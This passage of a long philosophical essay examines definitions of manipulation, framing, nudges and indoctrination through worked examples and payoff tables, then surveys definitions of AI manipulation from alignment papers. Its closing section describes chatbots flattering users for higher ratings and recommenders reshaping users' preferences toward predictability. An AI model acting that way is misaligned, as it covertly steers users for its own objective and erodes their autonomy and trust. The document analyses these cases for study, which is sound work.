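One of Cohen's examples suggests that the definition may also be too narrow. Michael has excellent advice for Rachel, which is to stop looking for a job and take a master's degree until the market improves. He plans to do the same, but he has noticed that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does. He gives his advice in a flat voice so that she won't suspect his plans. Cohen considers this manipulative. Yet Michael uses the flat voice so that Rachel can respond to good reasons, which is what Klenk asks of people who influence others.

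Massimo Renzo defines manipulation by a more specific aim, which is to interfere with people's efforts to respond to reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Like Gorin, Renzo thinks manipulators use people's reasoning instead of bypassing it, so his account fits reframing better than the bypassing view does. Its main difficulty is that "reasons" can mean either the reasons a person has based on what she knows or the reasons she would have if she knew everything.

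### Is there a definition to find?

Cohen suspects that philosophers keep finding counterexamples because manipulation has no exact definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his book argues that we see an influence as manipulation when it resembles operating a person like a machine. Features such as getting into someone's head, exploiting weaknesses, hiding what one is doing, and departing from what people expect in the situation strengthen the resemblance. No feature is necessary, and there is no sharp line between manipulation and other influence.

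Cohen uses two versions of a story to show that whether an influence is manipulative can depend on the situation. David is attracted to a friend of Dina's, who will probably come to a party if Dina does. In the first version, Dina asks David whether she should go. He truthfully says that she could make useful contacts there, hoping that she will bring her friend. In the second version, David knows that Dina is interested in him, and he approaches her with the same advice. Cohen considers only the second version manipulative, although David gives the same good reason and has the same motive in both.

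A concept without sharp borders can still be useful. Jongepier and Klenk adapt a comparison with mountains, which geologists can study without agreeing exactly how high a hill must be to count as one. But they point out that if no feature is common to all manipulation, no single moral objection can apply to all of it. Cohen's list of features is little help to two people who disagree about a borderline case, unless they agree on how much each feature matters.

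### Three cases

The table applies these accounts to the founder's false story, B's truthful disclosure and Gregory's treatment of Paula. The verdicts on the founder and B are inferences from the definitions.

| Manipulation as | The founder's false story | B's truthful disclosure | Gregory's gaslighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Partly, since the investor doesn't see how he chose the story | Probably not, since A could ask what he would do if she went right | Yes |
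| Trickery | Yes, if he knows it is false | Doubtful, since A believes nothing false | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No | Only partly |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interference with responding to reasons | Yes | Depends on which reasons count | Yes |
| Resemblance to operating a machine | Fairly strong | Weaker | Very strong |

B's disclosure is the most contested case. He told A only how he would reply if she went left. Because her rule was to choose the option with the best guaranteed outcome, this gave her good reason to go left. If she had also known how he would reply on the right, she would have had better reason to go right. On Renzo's account, B manipulated her if the relevant reasons include those she would have had with that knowledge, because he intended her to miss them.

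To call this manipulation on the trickery account, one would have to argue that B directed A's attention to the less important of two facts. It is more clearly manipulation on Klenk's account, because B chose what to reveal for its effect on A's move and would have told her about both replies if that had suited him better.

Gregory looks like an easy case only because he knows he is lying. Suppose a husband is one of Kate Abramson's unwitting gaslighters, who sincerely believes his wife's memory is hopeless. By his own standards he is correcting a false belief, so on Noggle's early account he isn't manipulating her. On Klenk's account he is manipulating her if he would have kept contradicting her however good her memory was. Marcia Baron would probably agree with Klenk. She argues that a manipulator need only intend to get someone to do something and be reckless about how he does it, and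 that he need not be aware of this intention.

### Nudges and unavoidable frames

The same question arises when someone deliberately presents a choice in a way that leads people to choose better. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call such non-coercive influences nudges. A cafeteria manager might put salad at eye level, or a surgeon might quote the survival rate to steer a patient towards an operation she needs.

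Some defenders of nudges argue that this can't be manipulation because some framing is unavoidable. The manager has to put something at eye level, and even a surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate has to say one of them first. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle replies with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. Jones deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. He isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable.

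The reply shows that a person can't justify a particular frame just by saying that there had to be one, but it doesn't show that choosing a frame deliberately is always wrong. Jones could also have chosen to stand where he would bump into the fewest people, and a surgeon can choose the wording that patients are least likely to misunderstand.

One of Gorin's examples shows how someone can exploit a frame using only true statements. A 90-year-old patient demands an expensive treatment for a condition that doesn't threaten her life. Her doctor thinks she has at most six months to live and that the treatment should go to someone who would benefit more. He has already decided not to provide it, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. Instead, he tells her that 10 percent of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90 percent do. She decides it is too risky and "refuses" it.

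Levy's theory of framing suggests that she could reasonably take his wording as advice. If she did, she would be right that he was against the treatment, but she would think he considered it dangerous, when he actually considered it futile for her and a poor use of scarce resources. If he had told her this, she could have objected or asked for a second opinion.

Gorin also imagines a patient whose severe depression makes it difficult for her to make a choice that fits her considered judgement. Her doctor uses framing to help her do so. Gorin thinks this is manipulation too, but not wrong in any respect.

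Philosophers disagree about the cafeteria as well. Noggle has argued that it is manipulative to make something more noticeable when its prominence has no bearing on the choice, because people then respond to a feature that shouldn't matter. Cohen agrees that a nudge like this can be manipulative but denies that the diners are making a mistake. Someone with a short lunch break who takes the salad in front of him acts sensibly, since a slightly tastier meal may not be worth several minutes of searching.

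### When and why is manipulation wrong?

Suppose an interrogator can manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Few people would say that he must not do it, so manipulation seems to be sometimes permissible. On one view, it is still always wrong to some extent (pro tanto wrong), though other considerations can outweigh this. On another, we should only presume it to be wrong (prima facie wrong), and in some situations there is nothing wrong with it at all. If an honest method would work equally well, the interrogator should prefer it on the first view but may have no moral reason to on the second.

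Baron combines the two. She thinks there is a presumption against manipulation that some situations remove completely. Examples might be a play that works on the audience's emotions or a feint in a football match. Where the presumption remains, manipulation is wrong to some extent, but a good enough purpose can justify it.

The most obvious reason for such a presumption is that manipulation often harms people. The founder may cost the investor her money, and Gregory nearly convinces Paula that she is mad. But harm can't be the whole explanation, because critics of nudges are not satisfied when defenders show that people benefit from them.

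Many philosophers think that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, people's ability to govern their own lives. Sarah Buss objects that manipulated people still make their own choices. She also doubts that an autonomous person would want to avoid manipulation entirely, since it often plays a part in falling in love. One could reply that people with false beliefs are less able to achieve the aims they have chosen, even if nobody has taken away their choices.

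A harder case for the autonomy view is a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. This seems to support her autonomy, and most of us would probably excuse the friend. But it would have been better to help her openly, which suggests there was still something wrong with the manipulation. Supporters of the autonomy view can answer that the friend briefly undermined her autonomy to protect it in the long run.

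Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that wrongful manipulators always violate some other right. Patricia Greenspan thinks whether manipulation is wrong depends on the terms of the relationship. Her view may be the best way to judge B's disclosure. A can't expect B to tell her about both of his replies if they are opponents in a card game, but she can if she is paying him to help her choose, and then the same true statement would wrong her.

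Cohen rejects even Baron's presumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that manipulation is not typically bad and only seems so because people think of the most extreme examples. He believes social life depends on it. His examples of manipulation on an ordinary morning include setting your alarm clock ten minutes fast, smiling at a grouchy landlord, and telling your daughter that if she gets dressed faster than you, it will prove she is a grown-up.

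Part of this disagreement is about what the word means, because manipulation will look less bad on average if it includes acts like smiling at a landlord. But Baron and Cohen could agree that the parent manipulates the daughter and does nothing wrong overall, and still disagree about whether the trick needed any justification. If the parent could have got her dressed just as quickly by explaining that they were late, anyone who thinks explaining would have been even slightly better believes something was wrong with the trick.

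## When is changing someone's outlook education?

A parent who tricks a daughter into getting dressed affects one morning, but a teacher who gets a bored student to love poetry may change what the student wants for the rest of his life, and so how he judges what the teacher did. Before the course, he would have called ten hours of Keats a waste of time, and afterwards he thinks his earlier self didn't know what he was missing. Each judgment rests on values that the other self rejects, so neither self is a neutral judge. The student's later approval therefore doesn't show that the change was education, since a recruit who has settled into a sect also thinks his earlier self didn't know what he was missing.

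### Which self should judge?

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, and also changes her core preferences or her sense of who she is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the first change with Paul's example of durian, a fruit that some people say smells like dead rats. You cannot learn from a description what it tastes like or whether you will like it. Becoming a parent can involve both changes. According to *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021), many parents come to prefer having had the very child they have, a preference nobody could have held before the child existed.

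Suppose Leo, who is leaving school, is choosing between accountancy and music. Either career would change what he cares about.

| | Payoff from accountancy | Payoff from music |
|---|---|---|
| By Leo's values now | 6 | 4 |
| By his values after some years as an accountant | 8 | 2 |
| By his values after some years as a musician | 3 | 9 |

If a teacher persuades him to take up music, she leaves him 2 points worse off by his current values and 6 points better off by the values he will acquire. Whichever career he chooses, he will be glad he chose it. Music has the highest score, 9, but that would make it the better choice only if a point meant as much to the musician as to the accountant, and the two have no common scale.

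The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit said that such a choice "straddles two discontinuous personalities with two different rationality bases". She thought any advice would arbitrarily favour one of the two. She didn't think Leo would be irrational to choose music, because there is no rational method for making the choice. Paul suggests that Leo could ask himself whether he wants new preferences. Agnes Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, objects that this reason is too general, since wanting new preferences is as good a reason to emigrate as to have a child.

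Smaller influences can raise the same problem. Cass Sunstein wants nudges to make people better off as judged by themselves, and *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of case. In the first, a nudge helps people get what they already know they want. In the second, it helps them overcome a lack of self-control. In the third, people would be content with the results of several different nudges, or the nudge itself produces the preference by which they later judge it. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, who prefers whichever health plan she starts with, whether it is a cheap plan with limited cover or an expensive one with better cover.

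Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that people's own judgement gives no unique answer when a choice will transform them. They think facts about welfare might still settle some cases, although it may be impossible to compare the kinds of good involved. Dietrich and List's theory avoids the problem only because it assumes that a person's deeper ranking stays fixed. If Leo comes to love music because he notices qualities that he would always have ranked highly, his earlier self can approve of the change. If the ranking itself changes, the problem of Ullmann-Margalit's two personalities returns.

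### Learning to value something

Callard thinks this picture leaves out the time in between, when a person is working to acquire a value and knows she doesn't fully grasp it yet. She observes that valuing something takes more than believing it is valuable. Callard believes opera is valuable, but she wouldn't travel to Germany to hear it. Someone who values opera is also moved by it, sees it as a reason to do things, and thinks these responses are appropriate.

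Callard describes two ways in which people change themselves. As a vegetarian visiting relatives in Hungary, she decided that a good guest would not refuse their food, so she tried to learn to enjoy meat. She calls this self-cultivation, because she already valued hospitality and could see in advance what the change was for. When she started a doctorate in Classics, by contrast, she would have said only something vague about a fulfilling life if asked what she hoped to gain. She came to see why it was worth doing only gradually, as she translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome and speak Latin. She calls this aspiration. Her *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) argues that an aspirant acts on a special kind of reason, which includes an awareness that her appreciation is defective and needs to improve.

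If Callard is right, Leo can begin with a few lessons and notice whether he is starting to hear what his teacher described. He doesn't have to hand his life over to a stranger with different values. A sceptic could reply that Leo already liked music a little, and that this explains his progress just as hospitality explained Callard's meat-eating. Aspiration would then be only self-cultivation with a less certain start. Callard expects this reply, and offers university teaching as an example that is hard to explain this way.

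On what Callard calls the parental model, teachers know what is good for students, and the students don't need to know. This suits young children but is disrespectful to adults. On the consumer model, students know what they want and pay for it. But a student who already knew what was good about an art history course would have little need for it. Callard concludes that students must be aspirants, who need help to see the value of what they are doing but must see it for themselves. Her own best teacher used to stare at her while she spoke and then say "Another sentence," and she was surprised to find that she always had one.

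This appealing description of good teaching also fits a skilled recruiter's work. A new member of a sect may study for thousands of hours, feel grateful to those who preserved the texts, and look for mentors to show him what he only partly understands. Callard acknowledges that she assumes the changes she discusses are improvements. Her account helps explain whether a change is a person's own work, but we need something else to decide whether that person has learned to appreciate a real value or talked themselves into a false one.

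### Teaching and indoctrination

Philosophers of education have tried to distinguish education from indoctrination, a word people often use for any lesson they dislike. According to the Blog of the APA's *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026), this habit has made real indoctrination harder to recognise.

Traditional definitions of indoctrination refer to the teacher's intention, the methods or the subject matter. Beddor (2023) tests the definition based on intention with two examples. Fred's teacher tells him that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, and he accepts this uncritically. It would be odd to say that she had indoctrinated him, perhaps because she didn't intend him to accept it uncritically. But Mark, a fervent Marxist who teaches political philosophy, might indoctrinate his students without intending to.

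Other philosophers look at the effect on the student. In their chapter "Indoctrination", Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena argue that indoctrination is teaching that produces close-minded belief. A close-minded person can't or won't give proper weight to reasons for a contrary belief, because she is too emotionally attached to her own. It has become part of who she is, so evidence against it feels like a threat. Harvey Siegel (2009), in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*, agrees that the effect on the student is what matters, but thinks the basic fault is a "non-evidential" style of belief, one that doesn't depend on evidence.

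Suppose three students are each 95 percent sure that a general won a battle by surprise. They then read a letter that is ten times as likely to exist if he didn't use surprise as if he did. By Bayes's rule, their odds should fall from 19:1 to 1.9:1, or about 66 percent. The first student lowers her confidence to 66 percent. The second stays at 95 because the general is a hero to her family and she can't bear to doubt him. The third also stays at 95, only because her teacher once said it and she has never been interested in evidence. The second student is indoctrinated on both Siegel's account and Callan and Arena's. The third is indoctrinated on Siegel's account, but Callan and Arena would call her credulous or lazy.

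Siegel's account seems more useful here, because a teacher who leaves students unable to use evidence has failed them whether or not they feel strongly about the subject. He adds that open-mindedness isn't enough for good thinking, since someone can be willing to reconsider and still reason badly. William Hare, whose work on open-mindedness Siegel discusses, gives the example of a person who commits a logical fallacy but withdraws the argument when someone points it out.

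Firm belief isn't evidence of indoctrination either. Suppose an astronomer thinks there is a one in a million chance that the Earth is flat. If she then sees evidence ten times as likely on a flat Earth as on a round one, she should raise that chance to about one in 100,000. She would look as stubborn as the second student, although she had updated correctly. To tell them apart, we would have to know how each would respond to much stronger evidence against their belief.

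Hand (2025), in *Does Indoctrination Still Matter*, rejects the common objection that teachers can't avoid indoctrination because small children have to accept a great deal before they can assess any of it. He also rejects the claims that indoctrination is impossible, that it is sometimes desirable and that it is not a distinctive fault of teaching. Adults also depend on what others tell them, and *What should educators do about bad beliefs?* argues that people who can't assess the evidence themselves should defer to experts. On Siegel's account, such deference can be respectable. A patient who trusts her doctor because he is well trained, and would stop if she learned he had faked his qualifications, is responding to evidence about the doctor.

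A single teacher doesn't always determine how a student holds a belief. *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) argues that indoctrination can be the work of a system of people with authority, each of whom helps to produce or reinforce closed minds. A history teacher might invite questions in class about the general, while the pupils' parents, newspapers and priests treat such questions as insults.

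### A mediator who helps and one who cheats

A change of outlook is easier to judge when it doesn't change people's values. Suppose Rosa runs a café, and Viktor owns the bakery that supplies it. Rosa wants to get deliveries early and pay late, while Viktor wants to deliver later and be paid early. Getting her way on deliveries is worth 8 to Rosa, and on payment it is worth 2. For Viktor, getting his way is worth 2 on deliveries and 8 on payment.

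| Agreement | Rosa's payoff | Viktor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| They meet halfway on both issues | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Rosa decides deliveries, Viktor decides payment | 8 | 8 |

If Rosa and Viktor each assume that the other shares their priorities, they will think the second agreement is impossible. Rosa would expect it to give Viktor only 2, so she wouldn't propose it. In the game she imagines, every agreement is worth a total of 10, so one person can gain only what the other loses.

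Real negotiators often make this mistake. In experiments that Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie published in 1990, most participants started out assuming that the other side's interests were directly opposed to their own, although the researchers had given the two sides different priorities. Some participants never noticed the difference, but those who discovered it early tended to reach better agreements. This doesn't prove that the discovery caused the better results, because skilled negotiators may be better at both discovering priorities and bargaining. But the discovery would clearly help Rosa and Viktor, because there are 6 points they can't get without it.

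A mediator asks each of them privately what matters most and, with their permission, tells them both that their priorities differ. They agree to trade and get 8 each. The mediator has changed how they see the interaction, from a contest to a partly shared problem, but Rosa still wants what she wanted before. Her earlier and later selves both prefer 8 to 5, so we don't have to decide whose preferences count. This is like Callard's self-cultivation and Sunstein's first kind of nudge.

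Now suppose that Rosa's priorities are the same as Viktor's. If she has to pay early, she won't be able to cover her staff's wages, so the payment date is worth 8 to her and the delivery time only 2. She hasn't realized this, but the mediator has, because he has seen her accounts. He is also a friend of Viktor's. He tells them, as the honest mediator did, that their priorities differ and that they should trade. Rosa agrees and leaves as pleased as she was in the first version, believing she has gained 8. She gets only 2, when meeting halfway would have given her 5, and Viktor still gets 8.

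### Is the new picture true, and does the sender believe it?

The most obvious difference between the two mediators is that one tells Rosa something true and the other something false. But an influence can give someone a true picture without being education. Beddor imagines a forced "Darwinist re-education" that would give people true beliefs about evolution but still be indoctrination. Lang, in *The DDI, ESK, and ME*, quotes Siegel making the same point, that the truth of what someone teaches doesn't settle whether the teaching is acceptable. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, observes that people can be dogmatic even about the Earth being round.

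Accuracy is also hard to apply to values, because Leo can't look up how much music ought to matter to him. And some pictures become accurate because someone believes them. Suppose a salesperson tells a customer who wants a cheap bicycle that she is obviously a serious cyclist, which he tells everybody. She buys an expensive one, rides it every day to justify the price, and a year later is a serious cyclist.

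The salesperson fails a different test, which is whether the sender believes what he says. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes the political theorist Keith Dowding's version of this test, a list of conditions under which persuasion is neither coercive nor manipulative. The reasons the sender offers must be the ones that convinced him, and he must want to find the truth or reach an agreement together with the receiver, which includes being willing to change his own mind. If he appeals to an emotion, he must feel it himself and for the same reason. A politician would violate this last condition if he made voters fear immigrants as criminals, when he himself feared that immigrants would become citizens and vote for his opponents.

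The conditions deal well with the salesperson and the dishonest mediator, but they are less helpful with Mark, the Marxist, who believes everything he teaches and gives his students the reasons that convinced him. Dowding could say that Mark isn't willing to change his own mind. But if he is willing, and his students still become dogmatic because they admire him so much, he may not have manipulated them, but he hasn't educated them very well.

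Dowding offers his conditions as sufficient for fair persuasion, so a sender can break one without manipulating anybody. For example, an atheist might remind a Christian friend that Christianity asks him to forgive his brother. This is a good reason for someone with the friend's beliefs, though it isn't the atheist's own reason for thinking he should forgive, and both know that the atheist doesn't share those beliefs. Noggle raises the further difficulty that a message can have many authors. If dozens of people work on a campaign advertisement and only some believe it, it is unclear whose beliefs count.

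### Would the influence work in the open, and alongside rivals?

A fair influence would perhaps still work if the receiver knew its purpose and method, but so would some unfair ones. Unlike the honest mediator, who can explain everything he is doing, the other one can't say, "I'm telling you this because Viktor is my friend, and I haven't mentioned your wages." But nagging and guilt trips, as we have seen, can work in the open, and so can some methods of indoctrination. Noggle mentions people's tendency to do as others do, which Jim Jones exploited in the People's Temple, an American sect in which more than 900 people died in 1978. Exploiting this tendency doesn't require deception. It might well work even if a sect told a recruit, "Live with us for a year and you'll believe what we believe."

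The test can also be too strict. A teacher may defend a bad argument as if she believed it so that her students will find the flaw. The exercise would be pointless if she announced this first, but she can tell them at the end of the lesson, and they would probably be amused. A fairer test may be whether the sender could explain the method soon afterwards without the receiver wanting to undo its effects.

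Another possible test of education is whether the learner has access to rival views. Gregory kept Paula away from other people, who might have corrected what he told her, and Rosa would have discovered the trick if she had asked her own accountant. But access doesn't help someone who has learned to use it badly. Callan and Arena point out that indoctrinated people may study opposing views closely in order to refute them and win converts. They know the evidence but don't base their beliefs on it.

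A teacher can also mislead students by presenting too many rival views. Ranalli considers a teacher who presents the case for a flat Earth, which could give students a false idea of where the evidence points. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, a false story can fit the known facts better than the truth does, as the founder's did. Beginners who hear both sides and choose the better fit may therefore end up further from the truth than if they had heard only one. Leaving a view out of a lesson is not a sign of indoctrination, though stopping students from finding out about it is.

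### Can the receiver change her mind later?

This test comes closest to Siegel's and to Callan and Arena's accounts, and it explains what is wrong with true beliefs that a student can't question. According to a Pomona College discussion of their chapter, Callan and Arena think teachers who indoctrinate exploit their greater power over students to deprive them of intellectual self-rule. A student who can still reconsider her beliefs has kept that self-rule, even if she never reconsiders them.

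However, a good education also changes people in ways they can't reverse. Someone who has learned to read can no longer look at a street sign and see only shapes. And being able to change one's mind helps little if it is too late to act on it. The dishonest mediator leaves Rosa's ability to think intact, and she will see that he was wrong when the wages are due, but by then she will have signed the contract.

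### Is the receiver better off, and is she glad?

People can benefit from a trick, so benefit can't be the test of whether changing someone's outlook is education. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at examining her own views. Suppose he does it by falsely telling her that all the other classes are full. Only the class educates her, even though she would never have taken it without the lie. A benefit test would make Rosa's case simple, since she gets 2 instead of 5, but we can't apply it to Leo until we have decided whether music is worth 4 or 9 to him.

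We can't always let the receiver decide by asking her afterwards, because if she would have endorsed the opposite influence just as warmly, her endorsement is no evidence that she got the right one. Asking works for Rosa, who will stop approving of the agreement when she can't pay her staff. It doesn't work for Mary, who would have approved of either health plan, or for Leo, who would have been glad of either career.

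Endorsement can even be a slightly bad sign. Suppose 80 percent of people who have had a good teacher are later glad of it, compared with 95 percent of people who have been through an indoctrinator's programme, because the programme also taught them to be glad. If a graduate is equally likely to have had either, her saying she is glad raises the chance that she was indoctrinated from 50 to 54 percent. We could ask whether she is still glad after hearing exactly how the influence worked. That explanation would change the answer Rosa gave before the wages were due, but not the answer of a recruit who knew the method from the start.

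### Comparing the tests

We can ask about disclosure, rival views and later revision without first deciding whether the earlier or the later self is right, which is an advantage over asking about benefit or endorsement. Suppose an honest philosophy course leads a devout student to lose her faith. She is relieved, though she would once have called it a disaster. We can still say that the course was education if her teacher was open about his aims, let her hear the best replies to his arguments and left her able to return to her faith. But the tests aren't completely neutral. Her parents may think that keeping her faith matters more than being able to question it, and they would reject a test that puts questioning first.

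The table applies the tests to the teacher who got a bored student to love poetry, the honest mediator, the bicycle salesperson and an indoctrinator. Suppose the indoctrinator runs a political youth camp. He sincerely believes a doctrine that is mostly true, and he says openly that he wants members to stay for life and that living together will bind them to the cause. He teaches rival doctrines only to refute them, and treats doubt as a betrayal of one's friends.

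No single test clearly passes both the teacher and the mediator and clearly fails both the salesperson and the indoctrinator. Testing for sincerity would rule out the salesperson but not the indoctrinator, who is sincere. Testing whether people can still change their minds would rule out the indoctrinator, whose followers hardly can, but not the salesperson, since the cyclist can change hers whenever she likes. A test for fair reframing therefore has to cover at least the sender's honesty and how the influence affects the receiver's ability to reconsider.

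| Test | Teacher | Mediator | Salesperson | Indoctrinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the new picture accurate? | Hard to say, since it is partly about values | Yes | Not when he says it | Mostly |
| Does the sender believe it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would it work if the receiver knew the purpose and method? | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Can the receiver consider rival pictures? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in other shops | Only as errors to refute |
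| Can the receiver change her mind later? | Yes | Yes, but the contract may bind her | Yes, but she may not get her money back | Hardly |
| Does the receiver benefit? | By his later values | By her earlier and later values | By her later values | By their later values, at least |
| Is the receiver glad afterwards? | Usually | Yes | Yes | Almost always |

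## How do formal definitions, laws and experiments draw the line?

We know the bicycle salesperson is insincere only because he is an invented character. Regulators and researchers can't read anyone's mind, so they need definitions based on things they can calculate, prove or count. Economists and logicians have proposed definitions that apply to any sender. Lawmakers and experimenters have lately paid more attention to AI systems, especially chatbots built on language models, which can talk to millions of people at once.

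### The information part and the framing part

In an appendix to their paper on model persuasion, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split a message's effect on the receiver into two parts. The information part is what she would gain on average by replacing her own interpretation of the evidence with the true one. The framing part is what she gains or loses by acting on the sender's interpretation instead of the true one. If V is her average payoff under a given interpretation, then:

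V(sender's) − V(own) = [V(true) − V(own)] + [V(sender's) − V(true)]

Suppose a woman is considering a house that is equally likely to be sound or damp. Net of the price, a sound house is worth 4 to her and a damp one −6, while walking away is worth 0. A damp meter gives a low reading in 80 percent of sound houses and 20 percent of damp ones. She has never used one and assumes that high and low readings are equally likely in any house, sound or damp. She therefore values buying at 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 whatever the meter shows, and walks away.

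If she understood the meter, she would buy after a low reading, because the house then has an 80 percent chance of being sound and buying is worth 2. She would not buy after a high reading, because buying is then worth −4.

The estate agent earns a commission on every sale. When the reading is low, he explains the meter truthfully. When it is high, he tells her that sound old walls always give a high reading and damp ones do so only one time in five. Under this story a high reading has a probability of 0.6, compared with 0.5 under her own view, so the story fits better and she adopts it. She now thinks the house is 83 percent likely to be sound (0.5 ÷ 0.6), and buys it. The true explanation of a low reading fits exactly as well as her own view, and we can assume she believes the agent in a tie. For 100 such houses, the results are:

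| Interpretation she acts on | Sound houses bought | Damp houses bought | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The true one | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| The agent's | 50 | 50 | −1 |

The information part is 1 and the framing part is −2, so she ends up 1 worse off than if she had never met him, although half of his explanations were true.

The information part can't be negative, because acting on the true interpretation never makes anyone worse off on average. For the same reason, the framing part can't be positive for the receiver. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also prove that the sender gains from framing exactly when the receiver loses from it, as long as the sender could have persuaded the receiver of the truth. This condition can fail, because people's own interpretations sometimes fit the evidence better than the truth does. Honest financial advisers, for example, have trouble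 convincing investors that stock returns are unpredictable, because investors see patterns in past prices.

Defining manipulation as a message with a negative framing part would be too broad, because it would include an agent who sincerely misunderstood the meter. The definition would cover the estate agent and the founder with five startups, as it should. The founder's investor already had the true interpretation, so framing was the message's only effect.

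The calculation also requires everything except the interpretation to stay fixed. Schwartzstein and Sunderam don't let the sender change the receiver's prior beliefs directly, and they prove that he could otherwise make her believe anything. He would only have to tell her that the belief he wants her to hold was right all along and that the evidence was bound to turn out as it did. They suggest this might really happen with people who haven't thought about a question enough to have prior beliefs.

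Splitting a message's effect into information and framing also requires payoffs to stay fixed. Suppose the agent doesn't mention the meter but asks the buyer to picture her children playing in the garden, and a sound house becomes worth 8 to her. Buying is now worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 1, so she buys. The message has left her better off by 1 under her new payoffs but worse off by 1 under her old ones. To split its effect, we would need to know how much she ought to value the garden.

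### A logic of influence

*Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) uses formal logic to define several kinds of influence. In its main example, John has back pain and looks for advice online. A bot tells him that a certain drug will remove the pain without causing dependency. In the logic, the bot counts as knowing that the drug is addictive. John buys the drug and starts taking it. His wife, Ann, then learns that the pills are dangerous and removes them from the closet, so he stops.

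The logic describes a situation as a set of possible courses of events. Each person considers some of them plausible, and each course of events is good, neutral or bad for that person. The logic distinguishes two kinds of rational people. An optimist chooses an action whose best plausible outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative, while a pessimist compares the worst plausible outcomes, much like the cautious player A, who wanted the highest guaranteed payoff.

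| Term | What the sender does |
|---|---|
| Influence | Knowingly ensures that the receiver, if rational, will bring something about that was not inevitable |
| Persuasion | Knowingly ensures that the receiver believes a claim |
| Deception | Persuades the receiver of a claim the sender believes to be false |
| Smooth-talking | Persuades the receiver of a claim without knowing whether it is true |
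| Malevolent deception | Deceives the receiver while believing that the false belief will be bad for the receiver |

Bonnet and colleagues also define benevolent deception, where the sender expects the false belief to help the receiver, and reckless deception, where the sender doesn't know whether it will help or harm them.

Bonnet and colleagues use these definitions to prove when persuasion leads to influence. Suppose the bot makes John believe that taking the drug could turn out well and that nothing else could. If he is an optimist, taking the drug is his only rational choice. So if the bot knows that he is an optimist and that he can take the drug, it has influenced him as well as persuaded him. To influence a pessimist, it would have to convince him that taking the drug can't turn out badly and that everything else can. Ann influences John without changing his beliefs, by removing one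 of his options. Bonnet and colleagues call this regimentation.

The logic assumes that people always know which actions are available to them, and that nothing anyone does can change how good or bad a course of events is for them. It can describe Ann taking an option away, but not the friend giving Anna and Ben a new one by telling them about a contract they had never thought of. It also can't describe a friend making Anna care more about Ben's friendship.

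The logic also has no separate category for misleading people with true statements. B told A truthfully how he would reply if she went left, and this led her to a worse outcome. Bonnet and colleagues would classify this as persuasion and influence, as they would an honest warning that the bridge ahead is closed.

### Early definitions for AI systems

AI researchers began to write their own definitions while philosophers were still disagreeing about theirs. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, combined three philosophical accounts instead of choosing between them. In their definition, an AI system manipulates a person if she responds to its message in a way that benefits the system, for at least one of these reasons:

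- the message bypassed her rational deliberation
- it gave her a faulty belief, desire or emotion
- it put her under pressure, because the system would impose a cost on her if she refused

A response benefits the system if it improves the system's score on the objective its developers trained it to pursue. A chatbot trained to get high ratings benefits from flattering a user into giving it five stars, but not from accidentally telling her the wrong date. The definition doesn't require intent, since nobody knows how to establish whether an AI system has any.

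Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition may be too broad. It could include shocking pictures that put people off smoking, a joke that relies on briefly misleading the audience, or a novel with a surprising twist. They accept this because they would rather notice too many cases than too few.

The definition may also be too narrow for reframing. Suppose a chatbot trained for high ratings gradually leads a user to care more about feeling reassured than about getting correct answers. Her ratings go up, so the chatbot benefits. But she has thought about every reply, and the chatbot has never threatened her. The definition therefore applies only if her new preference is faulty, and it doesn't explain how to tell whether a preference is faulty.

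*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of possible definitions of manipulation that depend on four criteria: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. One could test these criteria on a video service whose recommendations turn someone who watched a bit of everything into a devoted fan of chess videos.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would help it achieve its objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which uses the same framework, mentions that recommendation systems may have an incentive to make their users more predictable. A chess fan's next click is easy to predict, so a system may have an incentive to turn viewers into chess fans. The paper attributes intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect an objective. This excludes a system that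 turned one viewer into a chess fan by chance. The influence is covert if the viewer doesn't realise how the recommendations are changing her tastes. The paper recommends using covertness as an indicator of manipulation but not as its definition, because it is sometimes misleading. For instance, a definition based on covertness would miss open nagging and guilt trips.

Harm is the hardest criterion to apply here. Carroll and colleagues point out that we have to choose a baseline to measure it against, and that beliefs and preferences may not separate cleanly. We could compare the viewer's evenings with her earlier ones, or with those she would have had under neutral recommendations, if such a thing exists. She now prefers chess videos to either alternative. As with Leo's choice of career, we would have to decide which of her preferences to use, and the four criteria don't determine which.

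### What the European Union bans

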